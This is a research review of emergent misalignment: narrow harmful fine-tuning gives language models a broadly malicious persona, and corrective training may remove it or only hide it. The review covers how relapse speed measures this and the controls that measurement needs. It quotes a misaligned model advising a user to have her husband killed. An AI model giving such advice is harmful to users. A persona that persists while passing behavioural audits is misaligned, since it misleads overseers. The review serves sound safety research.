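# The return of misaligned personas after corrective training and further fine-tuning

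## Misaligned personas and the training that seems to remove them

Emergent misalignment is an unintended effect of training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers have found that when they train a well-behaved model a little further on one kind of harmful output, such as computer code with security holes, it also gives malicious answers about marriage, money and politics. Many of them describe the result as a misaligned persona, because the answers to unrelated questions read as if one unpleasant character had written them all. A small amount of further training on harmless examples, called corrective training, usually stops the character from appearing in tests. But misaligned answers can return when training continues, and how fast they return is a clue to whether the correction removed the character or only hid it.

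### How training sets a model's behaviour

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word in ordinary documents such as books, forum threads, news stories and code. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Post-training is a kind of fine-tuning, and experiments on emergent misalignment mostly consist of a series of fine-tuning runs.

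In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a finished answer, and training makes that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Both methods adjust the weights in small steps, one per batch of examples, so 30 steps with a batch size of four use 120 examples.

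To save compute, many researchers train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of the whole network. They freeze the original weights and replace an m × n weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is m × r, A is r × n, and r is a small number such as 32. Only A and B are trained. Researchers can later merge BA into W and train a new adapter on top.

### The insecure-code experiment

The standard example comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a *Nature* article on work they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had a security vulnerability, without warning or comment. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests, as intended.

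Surprisingly, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues print one answer to a user who had had enough of their husband and wanted to know what to do. It suggests that "having him killed could be a fresh start" and recommends a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about half.

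Those percentages are based on a judge model's scores. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, GPT-4o was given each question and answer and rated from 0 to 100 how well the answer fitted human values. It rated the answer's coherence in a separate prompt. Answers with a coherence score below 50 were excluded, and remaining answers with an alignment score below 30 counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate is the share of sampled answers counted as misaligned.

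The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions asked. The independent researcher Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the original study found 20% on its eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Rates from papers that use different questions and judges are therefore hard to compare. It is much safer to compare changes within one experiment.

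Betley and colleagues also ran controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the example had asked for vulnerable code, say for teaching purposes. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but showed no comparable malice elsewhere. The second control is the most informative, since the code is the same and only the apparent reason for writing it differs. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intent the assistant seems to have in the training examples.

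*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects also caused broad misalignment, and more of it than training on insecure code did. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers caused it too.

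The change can also come early in training. Betley and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten steps during fine-tuning. For roughly the first 40 steps, the probability of misaligned choices changed in much the same way whether the training code was secure or insecure. After that the two groups diverged, and the probability kept rising in the models trained on insecure code.

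### Why call it a persona

The persona hypothesis is meant to explain why training a model on code can change its advice about husbands. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest version. A model predicts the next word of a novel, an interview or a forum argument better if it represents who is speaking and what that person wants. Pretraining therefore leaves the model able to simulate many characters, called personas. Post-training selects one of them, a helpful assistant, and refines it.

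When a fine-tuning example shows the assistant answering a plain coding request with code that contains a hidden vulnerability, Marks and colleagues propose asking what sort of character would write that answer. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to write it than a competent and honest one, so training on the example shifts the assistant towards malice or sarcasm, and the shift appears wherever the assistant responds. The teaching-purposes control fits this account, because someone who supplies vulnerable code on request shows no sign of ill will. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely this explains assistant behaviour.

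Wang and colleagues searched for representations of characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into a large number of separate directions, or features, many of which a person can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning, then added or subtracted each one to see how the answers changed. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to the speech of morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. Wang and colleagues suggest that strengthening such a character is an efficient way for training to make bad code or bad advice more probable, and that this also strengthens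 the character's other habits.

Their reinforcement-learning result also supports this. Supervised training on thousands of bad answers might conceivably teach a bad character from nothing, because each written answer carries a lot of information. A reward is a single number, so if rewards are enough to bring the character out, the model probably had some representation of it already.

Nadaf tested that idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read identical answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. In four unrelated subject areas, the difference fell largely along the same few directions. Blocking those directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no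 effect. Adding the original directions to the untouched model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%. This is strong evidence that something persona-like exists in the model before it sees the bad data, though it comes from one model, and the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. It also doesn't show that pretraining put the directions there, since the model had already been through post-training.

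Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training, which would mean the model loses restraint rather than taking on a new character. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model that had never had post-training, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Betley and colleagues had to pose their questions inside a coding task, however, and they warn against relying on the exact figures. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) keeps the persona account, in which harmful fine-tuning pushes the assistant towards a darker character, but adds that the fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

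Whatever the mechanism, misbehavior spreads beyond the subject of training in a fairly regular way. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared how often fine-tuned models misbehave on that subject with how often they misbehave on others. After a probit transformation, a standard way to rescale percentages, the two rates fell roughly on a straight line, and the line was much the same for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Lowering the learning rate or shortening the run mostly moved a model down the line, so it misbehaved less on other subjects chiefly because it had learned less of the behavior it was trained on. Training only the later layers reduced the spread while leaving the trained behavior largely intact.

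### How little correction seems to be enough

Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it recommended crimes, and then trained it further on correct answers. They call the result emergent re-alignment. With secure code, misalignment fell to 0.1% after 35 steps at a batch size of four, and the remainder was a single ambiguous answer. The paper reports using 120 samples, although 35 steps of four would make 140; OpenAI's own summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives 30 steps and 120 examples. Either way, the correction took far fewer examples than the original misalignment. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment after the same 35 steps.

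Removing misalignment with 120 examples after installing it with 6,000 does not show that removal is fifty times easier, because 6,000 is the size of the dataset Wang and colleagues used, not the smallest amount that would have worked. In the Qwen runs, misalignment began to rise after a few dozen steps.

On a broader set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that every kind of misbehaviour declined during correction, but some kinds had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model corrected with good code also ended up less likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with good health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the same subject as the harmful training may reverse that training, while data from another subject may mainly suppress its spread.

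In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) systematically tested how much the choice of corrective data matters. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four kinds of task (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make twelve narrow datasets, each with a harmful and a harmless version of the same 4,100 training examples. They fine-tuned a model on each harmful set, merged the adapter into the weights, and then trained a separate new adapter on each of the twelve harmless sets. They ran all 144 combinations of harmful and corrective data on three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. A judge model scored the answers to 240 prompts on 29 subjects.

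Most combinations of harmful and corrective training data brought the misalignment rate close to zero. Harmless summaries of sports texts, for example, could generally undo the effect of harmful medical advice. The harm had spread less widely than the correction: it spread easily between subjects but much less easily between kinds of task. Askin and colleagues suggest, in a related experiment, that harm may spread less widely because of the extensive safety training these models had before they were misaligned.

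That related experiment used distillation, in which one model learns to match the word probabilities of another. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned models to match their original versions on 800 of the harmful examples that had made the models misaligned. The average misalignment rate still fell from 75.3% to 3.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 70.1% to 0.4% for Qwen3-14B.

The grid is evidence that corrections work broadly, but not that they work with few examples, because each correction used as many examples as the harmful training it was meant to repair. The evidence that a few examples can be enough comes from the GPT-4o result. In a one-week project described in *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues misaligned a small Llama model with dangerous medical advice, then returned it to its original level of alignment by training it on question-and-answer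 pairs drawn from optimistic essays about AI. A reader objected that they had not tried ordinary text unrelated to AI. Any further training might have removed the misalignment, in which case the content of the correction didn't matter. Networks do tend to lose recently learned material when they train on something else, and the objection applies with some force to any correction that nobody has compared with neutral training.

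### Erased, covered, or only less likely

All of these results are misalignment rates, and a rate near zero means only that almost none of the sampled answers crossed the judge's threshold for misalignment. Such a rate can miss changes inside the model. Wang and colleagues found that when 5% of a fine-tuning set consisted of bad examples, the misalignment score stayed at 0%, but the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active.

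The corrective training may have erased the persona, meaning that making the model misaligned again would take as much training as it would in a model that had never been misaligned. GPT-4o needed only a small amount of corrective training, which might be a reason to doubt that the persona was erased, but could also mean that the misalignment was a shallow change and quick to undo.

Alternatively, the correction may be an overlay that hides the disposition without removing its cause. This would fit the model that kept writing insecure code after being trained on good health advice, and reports of internal features that stay elevated after behaviour has recovered.

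The persona may instead have been there since pretraining, as one character among many, with harmful fine-tuning making it more likely to appear and corrective training making it less likely again. In that case, even a complete correction would at best return the model to its original, well-behaved state, in which the persona is still present. A relapse would also be harder to interpret. If a corrected model turns misaligned again soon after re-exposure (further fine-tuning on the kind of data that first made it misaligned), it may have kept something from its bad training, or it may just be as easy to corrupt as it was the first time.

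## What relearning speed can and cannot measure

The usual argument infers a hidden persona from a quick relapse, but a relapse can be judged quick only by comparing it with the training of a model without a bad history. If the persona returns with much less training than that model would need to acquire it, it is valid to conclude that the correction only covered the persona up.

### Savings

In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used relearning speed to measure his own memory. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited anywhere from twenty minutes to a month, and then learned them again. His measure, known as savings, was how much faster he learned them the second time. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) gives the example of someone who needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it a day later, which is a savings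 of 5 out of 25, or 20%. Savings can detect memory that ordinary tests miss, since a person who cannot recite a list may still relearn it faster than they would learn a new one.

*Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) shows that if memory strength grows in proportion to study time and then fades to some fraction of its peak, savings equals that fraction, whatever level of performance counts as having learned the list. Ebbinghaus's data fit the assumption well. His relearning time fell almost linearly as he studied more the day before, from 1,270 seconds with no earlier study to 454 seconds after 64 repetitions. T. O. Nelson objected that if learning is not linear, savings scores cannot be meaningfully compared with one another. This objection may apply to fine-tuning a network, where learning is not guaranteed to be linear.

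Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the same idea to dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. It considers a capability completely removed if restoring it is about as hard as creating it in a model that never developed it. The paper adds that partial removal can still reduce risk, because making the capability any harder to restore makes misuse harder, particularly when the developer keeps the model's weights private. The same standard applies to personas, even though a persona is a disposition and a well-behaved model may already know everything it needs to give malicious advice. A persona is erased if restoring it is about as hard as instilling it in a model that never had it.

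To put a number on it, choose a misalignment rate that counts as a relapse, say 10%. Let k_C be the number of re-exposure steps after which the corrected model reaches that rate, and k_F the number for a fresh control, a model that never had the persona and receives the same data. Then

savings = 1 − k_C / k_F

If the corrected model relapses after 50 steps and the fresh control takes 200, savings are 75%. Zero savings mean the earlier misalignment made no difference to the speed of learning, and negative savings mean the corrected model took longer than the fresh one. If the fresh control never reaches 10%, k_F is unknown and the length of the run gives only a lower limit on savings.

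### What a fair comparison needs

Ebbinghaus had to use his own first attempt at a list as the baseline. Researchers can get a better baseline for a network by keeping a copy of the model from before the harmful training and retraining it on exactly the same examples. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, name the lack of a reliable baseline as the main weakness of relearning time as a test. Without one, the number of steps can't be used to determine whether knowledge was hidden or removed.

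Their own solution is to retrain the model on some of the facts it should have forgotten and test it on the rest, without timing the relearning. They choose facts so unrelated that learning some cannot help the model guess the others, so if the untaught facts come back, the model must still have held them. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tested that left the model's other abilities largely intact.

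The method doesn't transfer to emergent misalignment. It requires that training on one part of the material not bring out the other part in a model that never learned either. Emergent misalignment fails this requirement, because training on insecure code changes a model's marital advice even when the model has no history of misalignment. A fresh control is therefore unavoidable.

The best evidence that comparing relearning speeds can reveal differences that don't show in models' outputs comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a small language model on a billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost the same in both languages. When they trained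 both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle.

To test whether imitation itself caused the difference, Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialised network to copy the oracle. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The faster relearning must therefore have come from the earlier Korean training, whose effects persisted even after the model learned to imitate almost perfectly an oracle that had never been trained on Korean. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same pattern. These experiments concern capabilities built up during a model's main training, however, and a persona that emerges from a few thousand fine-tuning examples may leave much less behind.

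Imitating the oracle also matched the models' starting behaviour. If the corrected model still gives a few more bad answers than the fresh control when re-exposure begins, some of its savings come only from that head start. Matching is difficult in practice. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, planned to compare models only once their answers had become equivalent, but gave up the plan because the models never came within the margin he had set. He then found that two models with the same history, differing only in the random seed, were further apart than that margin. One recipe did bring the models together, but only by severely damaging them.

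Zhou's experiment is still a good example of the other controls. He taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, invented facts such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. One control model was trained on the same names and answers equally often, but never together. Another was trained on each name paired with a wrong answer. He then trained all the models on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones, and finally retrained them on the original facts.

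With all three random seeds, the model relearned facts it had once been taught faster than it learned matched facts it had never seen. Prior learning saved about 0.69 of a training step out of the 3.7 to 4.0 that a never-seen fact required, or about 18%. Models that had been taught wrong answers showed no gain, and on average they took slightly longer than on the matched facts. This suggests that the saving came from having learned the fact itself, and that practice with the names or the type of question contributed little. The effect is small and was measured in one model.

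Matching the amount of training also matters because extra training might change how fast a network learns new data. By the time re-exposure starts, a corrected model has gone through two more fine-tuning runs than the original model. Ebbinghaus faced the same difficulty, since people get better at learning syllables with practice, and Murre and Dros had their subject work through 33 practice lists before the experiment began. For a language model, the equivalent is a fresh control trained on harmless examples instead of the harmful ones, and then on the same corrective data.

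Neutral training is also a useful control for the correction. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) started from misaligned models with a misalignment rate of 28.5% and trained them for 107 more steps. Training on corrected versions of the bad examples lowered the rate to 2.4%, while training on the same number of ordinary chat examples, unrelated to the harm, lowered it to 14.9%. About half of the apparent correction would therefore have happened with any further training of that length. If a model trained on ordinary chat relapses as quickly as a corrected one, the corrective content added no lasting benefit.

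The re-exposure data must be the same for both models, even in features that seem irrelevant. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, corrected it with safe advice, and trained it on the risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 examples and then appeared to resist the second round of harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues shortened them to match, the corrected model could become misaligned again.

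The optimiser should also be the same. Common optimisers keep running averages of recent gradients, so a run that inherits these averages from the previous stage depends on more than its starting weights. Zhou began every relearning run with a new optimiser.

Finally, a single fresh control may be unrepresentative. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) looked for emergent misalignment in a range of open models and random seeds, and detected it in only 6 of 23 tests after correcting for multiple comparisons. If the same procedure can misalign one copy of a model and barely affect another, k_F varies between copies, and a corrected model has to be compared with several fresh ones.

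### The floor problem

Matching the two models' starting behaviour requires measuring it, and sampling answers is a poor way to measure rare events. Suppose a corrected model gives a misaligned answer 1% of the time and a fresh control does so 0.01% of the time. In a test of 100 answers, the control will almost certainly give no misaligned ones, and the corrected model has a 37% chance of giving none (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If neither gives any, both score 0% and seem to have the same starting behaviour.

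The corrected model and the fresh control start with different rates of bad answers, and the difference is large in log-odds, the scale that matters for training. The log-odds of an event with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about −9.2 for a rate of 0.01%, −4.6 for 1% and −2.2 for 10%. Suppose the corrected model starts at 1% and the control at 0.01%, and each step of re-exposure raises the log-odds of a bad answer by 0.1 in both. The corrected model then reaches 10% after about 24 steps and the control after about 70. The savings in steps are 66%, although both models learn at the same speed.

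There is some reason to think of training in terms of log-odds, though it does not have to work that way. A language model converts its raw scores for each possible next word, called logits, into probabilities using a function that flattens out near zero and one. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a formula in which a small change to the logits moves the probability of an aligned answer in proportion to p(1 − p). That factor is about a hundred times larger at a rate of 1% than at 0.01%. The same change to the logits is therefore easy to see in a model at 1%, but invisible in a model at 0.01% until its rate has climbed high enough to detect.

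The result also depends on the rate chosen as the mark of a relapse:

| Rate that counts as a relapse | Steps from 1% | Steps from 0.01% | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 53 | 87% |
| 10% | 24 | 70 | 66% |
| 50% | 46 | 92 | 50% |

The corrected model is 46 steps ahead in every row, but the share of steps saved is larger when the threshold takes fewer steps to reach. Murre and Chessa prove that the choice of threshold makes no difference when the learner starts from nothing and the first round of study ends exactly at the threshold. A harmful fine-tuning run, however, usually ends when the dataset runs out. Experiments that use different thresholds can therefore produce quite different savings for the same underlying change, so a careful report would include the whole relearning curve.

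A head start is in one sense a kind of overlay, because a model that misbehaves a hundred times as often as the original has kept something from its bad training. But a large enough test would find this residue without any retraining, and a little more corrective training might remove it. If a model instead starts level with the fresh control and then climbs faster, no test of its answers before retraining would reveal this difference. A plot of log-odds against training steps helps to separate the two cases, since a head start gives a line parallel to the control's and faster learning gives a steeper one.

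Zhou's main measure similarly compares how much the log-odds rise from each model's own starting level. The previously taught facts still began with a small advantage of about 0.4 in log-odds, but the faster relearning remained after Zhou adjusted for it statistically.

More sampling would help, but a tester needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one bad answer from a model with a rate of 0.01%. Huang and colleagues begin re-exposure at a corrected checkpoint whose misalignment rate has returned to about that of the original model. With only 44 test prompts, however, they accept a gap of up to three percentage points, so rates of 1% and 0.01% would count as equal.

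Dividing to adjust for the starting rate doesn't help much either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) divides each rise in misalignment by the room left above the untouched model's rate, which is sensible for models that misbehave often to begin with. But when one model starts at 1% and the other at 0.01%, the room left is 99% and 99.99%, so the division barely changes either result.

A better option is to read probabilities directly. Nadaf prepared a misaligned and an aligned answer of similar length for each test question, and measured how much more probable one was than the other under the model. His untouched Qwen model gave no misaligned answers in 400 samples, but this margin still showed the effect of fine-tuning in fine detail. However, it only compares prepared answers, which the model might never write by itself. It is also not specific to harm. In Nadaf's tests, a first training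 step on ordinary chat moved the margin towards the misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did. Using the margin on corrected models would therefore require the same neutral control as the other measures.

Wang and colleagues ran into this floor when they trained a model to cheat on coding problems. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, although the feature they call the toxic persona was more active than before. Whether that increased activity amounts to a hidden persona is a separate question.

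### When a fast return proves little

A relapse after 30 steps may be no faster than a first onset. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues on an open Qwen model with no history of misalignment, the insecure-code runs diverged from the controls after roughly 40 steps. Suppose a fresh control reaches the chosen rate in 35 steps and the corrected model in 30. The savings are 14%, but the difference is within the noise. At a true rate of 10%, a test of 100 answers has a standard error of three percentage points, which in the illustration above corresponds to three or four steps in either direction for each model.

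If pretraining already supplied the character, as the persona hypothesis holds, even a perfectly corrected model would relapse quickly. The DeepMind standard would count the persona as completely removed, because restoring it would take as much training as creating it did, even though both take little. This is the main reason the standard suits dispositions less well than capabilities. Teaching a model Korean from nothing takes a lot of training, so there is plenty of room for relearning to be measurably faster, whereas a persona that appears after 40 steps leaves very little.

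k_C may be the more useful number for deciding whether to release a model, because it measures how much bad data the model can take before it becomes misaligned again. Finding out what the correction did to the model requires comparing k_C with k_F. If k_C is low and savings are near zero, the model is fragile, but no more so than it was before anyone misaligned it. Experimenters can make the comparison more precise by lowering the learning rate, so that both models take more steps to become misaligned, and by testing the models often during training.

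### When a slow return misleads

Slow relearning does not prove that corrective training erased the misaligned persona, even if the corrected model is as slow as the fresh control or slower. Erasure alone would at most return the model to the control's speed, so if a corrected model takes longer than the control, something in the correction must be slowing it down.

One possibility is that corrective training overshoots, pushing a persona below its natural rate so that it has further to climb when re-exposure begins. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared several unlearning methods against a reference model retrained without the material. Methods that push down the probability of the unwanted text suppressed it below the reference model's level, and they ended up further from that model than methods that aim to restore the original behaviour. On TOFU, an unlearning benchmark,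 the distance was 0.7 to 1.2 for the suppressing methods and about 0.1 for the restoring ones. With image generators, *UNO* (2025) found a case of slower return on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. After a short relearning run, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than a model retrained from scratch. Other datasets gave different results, and the comparison used a single run.

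Overshoot can also hide faster learning. For example, a fresh control that starts at log-odds of −9.2 and gains 0.1 per step reaches 10% in 70 steps. If correction pushes another model down to −12, but a surviving trace of the persona makes it learn 40% faster, at 0.14 per step, it also reaches 10% in 70 steps. Savings are then zero even though a trace survived. Savings near zero are good evidence of erasure only when the starting points also match.

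Some training methods aim to slow later fine-tuning without removing anything, and Deeb and Roger note that these methods easily make relearning time misleading. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) kept training such protected models on harmful data and found that in most cases the protection delayed the harmful behaviour without preventing it. Slow return has also turned out to reflect suppression rather than removal in small networks whose training history is fully known.

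Even a properly measured k_C applies only to one choice of retraining data and learning rate. The standard of removal concerns the least retraining that brings a behaviour back, and a single choice gives only an upper limit on that amount. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the fastest relearning at each number of steps. The choice of data may matter more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) retrained unlearned models on harmless text that resembled the forgotten material in either topic or sentence structure. In one setting, text on the same topic recovered nothing even after many steps, while text with the same structure restored the forgotten words after a few.

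## Experiments that misalign, correct and misalign again

In three studies from 2026, researchers fine-tuned language models on harmful data, corrected them, and then fine-tuned them on harmful data again. Their results seem at first to contradict one another. Huang and colleagues found that a corrected model becomes misaligned again sooner if its original harmful training lasted longer. Rao and colleagues' corrected model seemed unable to become misaligned again until they shortened the corrective answers. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues put one model through five cycles and found that harmful training had a weaker effect each time.

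None of the three teams reports how many steps a corrected model and a fresh control need to reach the same misalignment rate, so savings can't be calculated from their results. The results do show the direction of the effect of earlier misalignment under different conditions.

### Longer exposure, faster return

Huang and colleagues used base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, to separate the effects of their own training from those of earlier safety training. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Qwen3-8B already shows some safety alignment as released, so they left it out of their tests of safe behaviour. They first trained each model briefly on ordinary instructions and answers so that it would respond to requests. In the experiment itself, they updated all the weights instead of using an adapter.

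The experiment had three stages: harmful, corrective and re-exposure. In the harmful and re-exposure stages, the models trained on wrong or dangerous advice from data that Wang and colleagues had used. In the corrective stage, they trained on good advice. Each stage drew on 8,192 examples. Huang and colleagues mainly varied the length of the harmful stage, which lasted 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 steps.

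Re-exposure began from the saved copy of the corrected model whose misalignment rate was closest to the original model's. ShieldGemma-9B, a content-moderation model, judged the answers to the 44 test prompts. Each result is based on three runs with different random seeds.

Correction worked within a few steps, about as quickly after a long harmful stage as after a short one. On re-exposure, however, misalignment climbed faster in the models whose harmful stage had been longer, and this pattern held across the models Huang and colleagues tested. They call this rehearsal priming. Their explanation is that the harmful stage lastingly changes which harmful answers the model would give if it gave one. A misalignment rate does not measure this change because it only counts how often such answers appear.

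They present the speeds as curves, without step counts, and describe no control in which a model skipped the harmful stage before the re-exposure run. In their introduction they call the second learning substantially faster than the first, and the curve from the harmful stage could serve as a rough baseline, much as Ebbinghaus used his own first attempt at a list. But by re-exposure the model has also spent a whole stage training on good advice, which answers similar questions in a similar style. That alone might make it quicker to learn any advice, including bad advice.

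Comparing different lengths of exposure is more informative. All four groups of models went through correction and started re-exposure at about the same measured rate. If the group with 1,024 harmful steps then becomes misaligned again faster than the group with 128, something from the harmful stage has probably survived correction. The main alternative is that the starting rates differed by too little for a test with 44 prompts to detect, since a small head start can look like faster learning.

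The length of the harmful stage may also matter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually master the narrow task before broad misalignment develops, so stopping early avoids the misalignment in most cases while keeping more than 90% of the task performance. A model stopped at 128 steps may therefore have learned to give bad advice without taking on much of a bad character, and would have less of one to return to. Training history would still have an effect in that case, but the cause would be how far the persona had developed, and the number of steps would only be a proxy for that.

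Huang and colleagues found the same effect in settings unrelated to personas. In one experiment, they trained models on positive film reviews, then negative ones, then positive ones again, and in another they reversed the order. In a third, models learned safe answers to malicious prompts, then unsafe ones, then safe ones again. In all three, longer initial training led to faster relearning. This makes it more credible that the effect is a general feature of fine-tuning, so a quick return to bad advice is weaker evidence of a hidden malicious character and needs no more special explanation than a quick return to positive film reviews.

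The effect can also work in the developer's favour. In the safety setting, unsafe training wore away safe behaviour, which then came back faster.

### What survived in the matched models

Huang and colleagues also looked for the surviving change directly. They took the copies of Gemma-2-2B whose behaviour had returned to the original level and measured the average log-probability per token of the answers from the first stage of training. The table gives the rise over the original model, calculated from their figures. The answers are the harmful ones in the bad-advice rows and the safe ones in the safety row.

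| Length of first stage (steps) | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, seed 1 | +0.24 | +0.21 | +0.39 | +0.19 |
| Bad advice, seed 2 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.14 | +0.18 |
| Bad advice, seed 3 | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.18 |
| Safety setting, mean of three seeds | +0.23 | +0.27 | +0.31 | +0.34 |

A rise of 0.18 means that a typical token of the old training answers is about 20% more probable than under the original model. Every entry is positive, so the model did not fully return to its original state in any case. In the safety setting, the residue also grows steadily with the length of the first stage, as expected from rehearsal priming.

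The pattern is much less regular for bad advice. With every seed, the residue was smaller after 256 steps than after 128, and with seed 1 the longest exposure left the smallest residue. Huang and colleagues describe the trend as the same up to some noise. With three seeds and one 2-billion-parameter model, it is about as fair to say that the size of the residue did not clearly depend on how long the training lasted.

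The original model is also a poor baseline for that residue, because it never went through the corrective stage. Good and bad advice share most of their vocabulary and the same format, so training on good advice probably makes the wording of bad advice more probable too. Some of the jump between the original model and the models with 128 harmful steps could therefore come from the correction. Comparison with a model that had received only the corrective stage would show how much.

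Despite these gaps, the table shows that two models with equal scores on a behavioural test can still differ in ways that depend on their training. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should not audit alignment by behaviour alone. They cannot measure their theory's forces in a large model, so they offer the experiments only as evidence that the observed behaviour is consistent with the theory.

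### Loops of risky and safe financial advice

Rao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has already had post-training and is much closer to a model that people use. They built on a set of model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a particular misbehaviour so that they can study it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Ed and Anna had used three new datasets to train small models that were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier ones. They also showed that a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible kind, is enough to produce emergent misalignment.

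Rao and colleagues chose the risky financial advice dataset from this earlier work because it had produced the strongest misalignment. They had GPT-4o write a safe answer to match each risky one, which gave 6,000 pairs. In the bad-good-bad loop, they trained the model on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. In the good-bad-good loop, they trained it on safe advice, then risky advice, then safe advice again. They ran experiments with a single rank-1 adapter and with larger rank-32 adapters on all the usual parts of the network.

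To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had GPT-4o-mini score them, using the same cut-offs for alignment and coherence as Betley and colleagues. With only eight questions, a change in the answers to one can move the overall rate by up to 12.5 percentage points.

In the bad-good-bad loop, misalignment rose sharply during training on risky advice, then dropped within 40 examples (five training steps) of safe advice. It stayed low for the rest of the corrective phase and, with both adapter sizes, when training on risky advice resumed. Rao and colleagues at first took this to mean that misalignment might be so superficial that a simple correction could stop it from resurfacing.

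Shortening the safe answers to match the length of the risky ones removed the resistance, and the trends were similar with bad medical advice. The resistance was therefore not a reliable property of corrected models.

Rao and colleagues describe the effect of this control in two ways. In the abstract, they write that the apparent rapid correction largely disappeared. In the results section, they instead report that the corrected model was open to misalignment again, and they caption the plot as showing a trend of re-alignment. These claims differ, because a model can be quick to correct and also easy to misalign afterwards. The loss of resistance to renewed misalignment is the better supported claim. It is unclear whether 40 examples would still be enough to correct the model with shorter answers.

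Even the figure of 40 examples is hard to interpret, because 40 long answers contain more tokens, and so provide more training, than 40 short ones. The timing of the recovery is also uncertain. Rao and colleagues place it at step five, but they saved a copy of the model every five steps and write that they tested every 25th copy, which does not fit easily with that timing.

The paper also does not compare the speed of the second misalignment with that of the first, so the model may have relapsed faster, more slowly or at the same speed. The bad-good-bad loops would suit this comparison because their first and last phases use the same data and measurements, but the paper reports the result only as rates plotted over each phase.

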